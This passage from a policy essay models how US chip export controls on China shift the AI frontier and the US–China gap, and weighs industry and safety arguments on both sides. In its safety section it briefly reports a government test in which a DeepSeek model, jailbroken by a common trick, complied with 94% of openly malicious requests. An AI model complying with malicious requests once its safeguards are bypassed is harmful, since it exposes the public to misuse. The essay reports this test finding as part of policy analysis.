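The cases below combine the channels to show how much the answer depends on chip supply and on Chinese ideas. They use the stocks from the first table and assume that software efficiency triples each year. They leave out the second chip industry and the tendency of improvements to get harder to find.

| Case | Frontier after 1 year of controls | After 4 years |
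|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply, no useful Chinese ideas | 23 days earlier | 40 days earlier |
| Fixed supply, Chinese ideas supply 20% of American software progress | 13 days earlier | 1 day later |
| The same, but scarcity makes Chinese research 41% more productive | 25 days earlier | 50 days earlier |
| Supply expands, Chinese ideas supply 20% | 9 days later | 37 days later |
| The same, and lost sales cut compute growth to 2.4-fold a year | 18 days later | 82 days later |

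The controls can therefore speed up or slow down the frontier, but by less than three months in all five cases. When the blocs share software, the same difference in compute lengthens China's lag by five to six months. The controls therefore mainly change the gap between the blocs. For new chips made in 2026, when supply was nearly fixed, they probably also sped up the frontier slightly. There is much less reason to expect a speed-up four years ahead, since new memory factories should make supply more flexible.

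The calculation leaves out the possibility that China would take the lead. The best estimates put Chinese models five to eight months behind, so five or six more months of progress could bring them close to the frontier. A Chinese company with free access to chips might then release the world's best model, or push American companies to release theirs sooner. In either case, the controls would slow the frontier by more than the table shows.

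### The case for the controls

Supporters of export controls care mainly about the gap between the two countries, and regard compute as the main American advantage. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. With a quarter of those chips each, four Chinese companies could each build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

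Anthropic adds that a lead in compute grows by itself, because extra chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It cites Chinese executives who describe the shortage of chips as a serious constraint, including one who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Their statements are stronger evidence than American claims about Chinese difficulties, although executives who want chips have a reason to stress their need.

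Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and buys compute from the same limited supply. If chips denied to China go to American buyers, Anthropic and its cloud suppliers benefit.

### The case against the controls

The best argument against the controls is that they strengthen Huawei in the long run by protecting its home market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, Huang says the policy has "largely backfired".

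Kumar (2025), an engineering professor, argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, so China can succeed without them by paying more. The argument fits a single training run, which a company can do on many slower chips, but not a whole industry when China cannot make or smuggle enough chips at any price.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in the debate, though fixed supply complicates it. If Nvidia can sell every chip at home, it loses few sales to the controls, but Chinese demand would still let it charge more and would protect it if American demand fell. Long works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, according to a note to an article by its president, Castro (2026). RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* is by the chief executive of a company that manages AI data centres. It predicted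 that Huawei would make 5 million 910C-class chips in 2026, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for all Huawei's AI chips.

Liu and colleagues, two of whom work at Fudan University in Shanghai, offer better evidence for the opponents because they measure how firms responded instead of relying on forecasts. But their study covers innovation in general and does not show that the affected firms caught up with American ones.

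The historical evidence does not clearly support either side. Bloomfield and Gordon describe the American controls of the Cold War as largely successful, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review that found no "substantial evidence" that the controls significantly affected Soviet technology.

### Buying time or adding to the race

People who worry most about dangerous AI judge the controls by whether they leave more time to make it safe. A faster frontier leaves less time, but a wider gap lets the leader slow down without losing its place. In the fixed-supply case, the controls bring the frontier forward by 38 days and widen the hardware lag by almost 13 months:

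38 days ÷ 385 days ≈ 10%

The controls would therefore delay the world frontier only if American developers used at least a tenth of their extra lead to proceed more cautiously. That threshold is low, but the controls do not require developers to meet it.

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support keeping Chinese developers behind, but they do not show that American developers would use a longer lead to slow down. American companies also race one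 another, and the controls do not reduce that competition.

Controls could also make later cooperation harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the controls may antagonise China and push its companies towards domestic chips. Washington could require Nvidia, but not Huawei, to build safeguards such as location checks into its chips. An agreement to limit AI development would then depend on Beijing's willingness to accept inspections.
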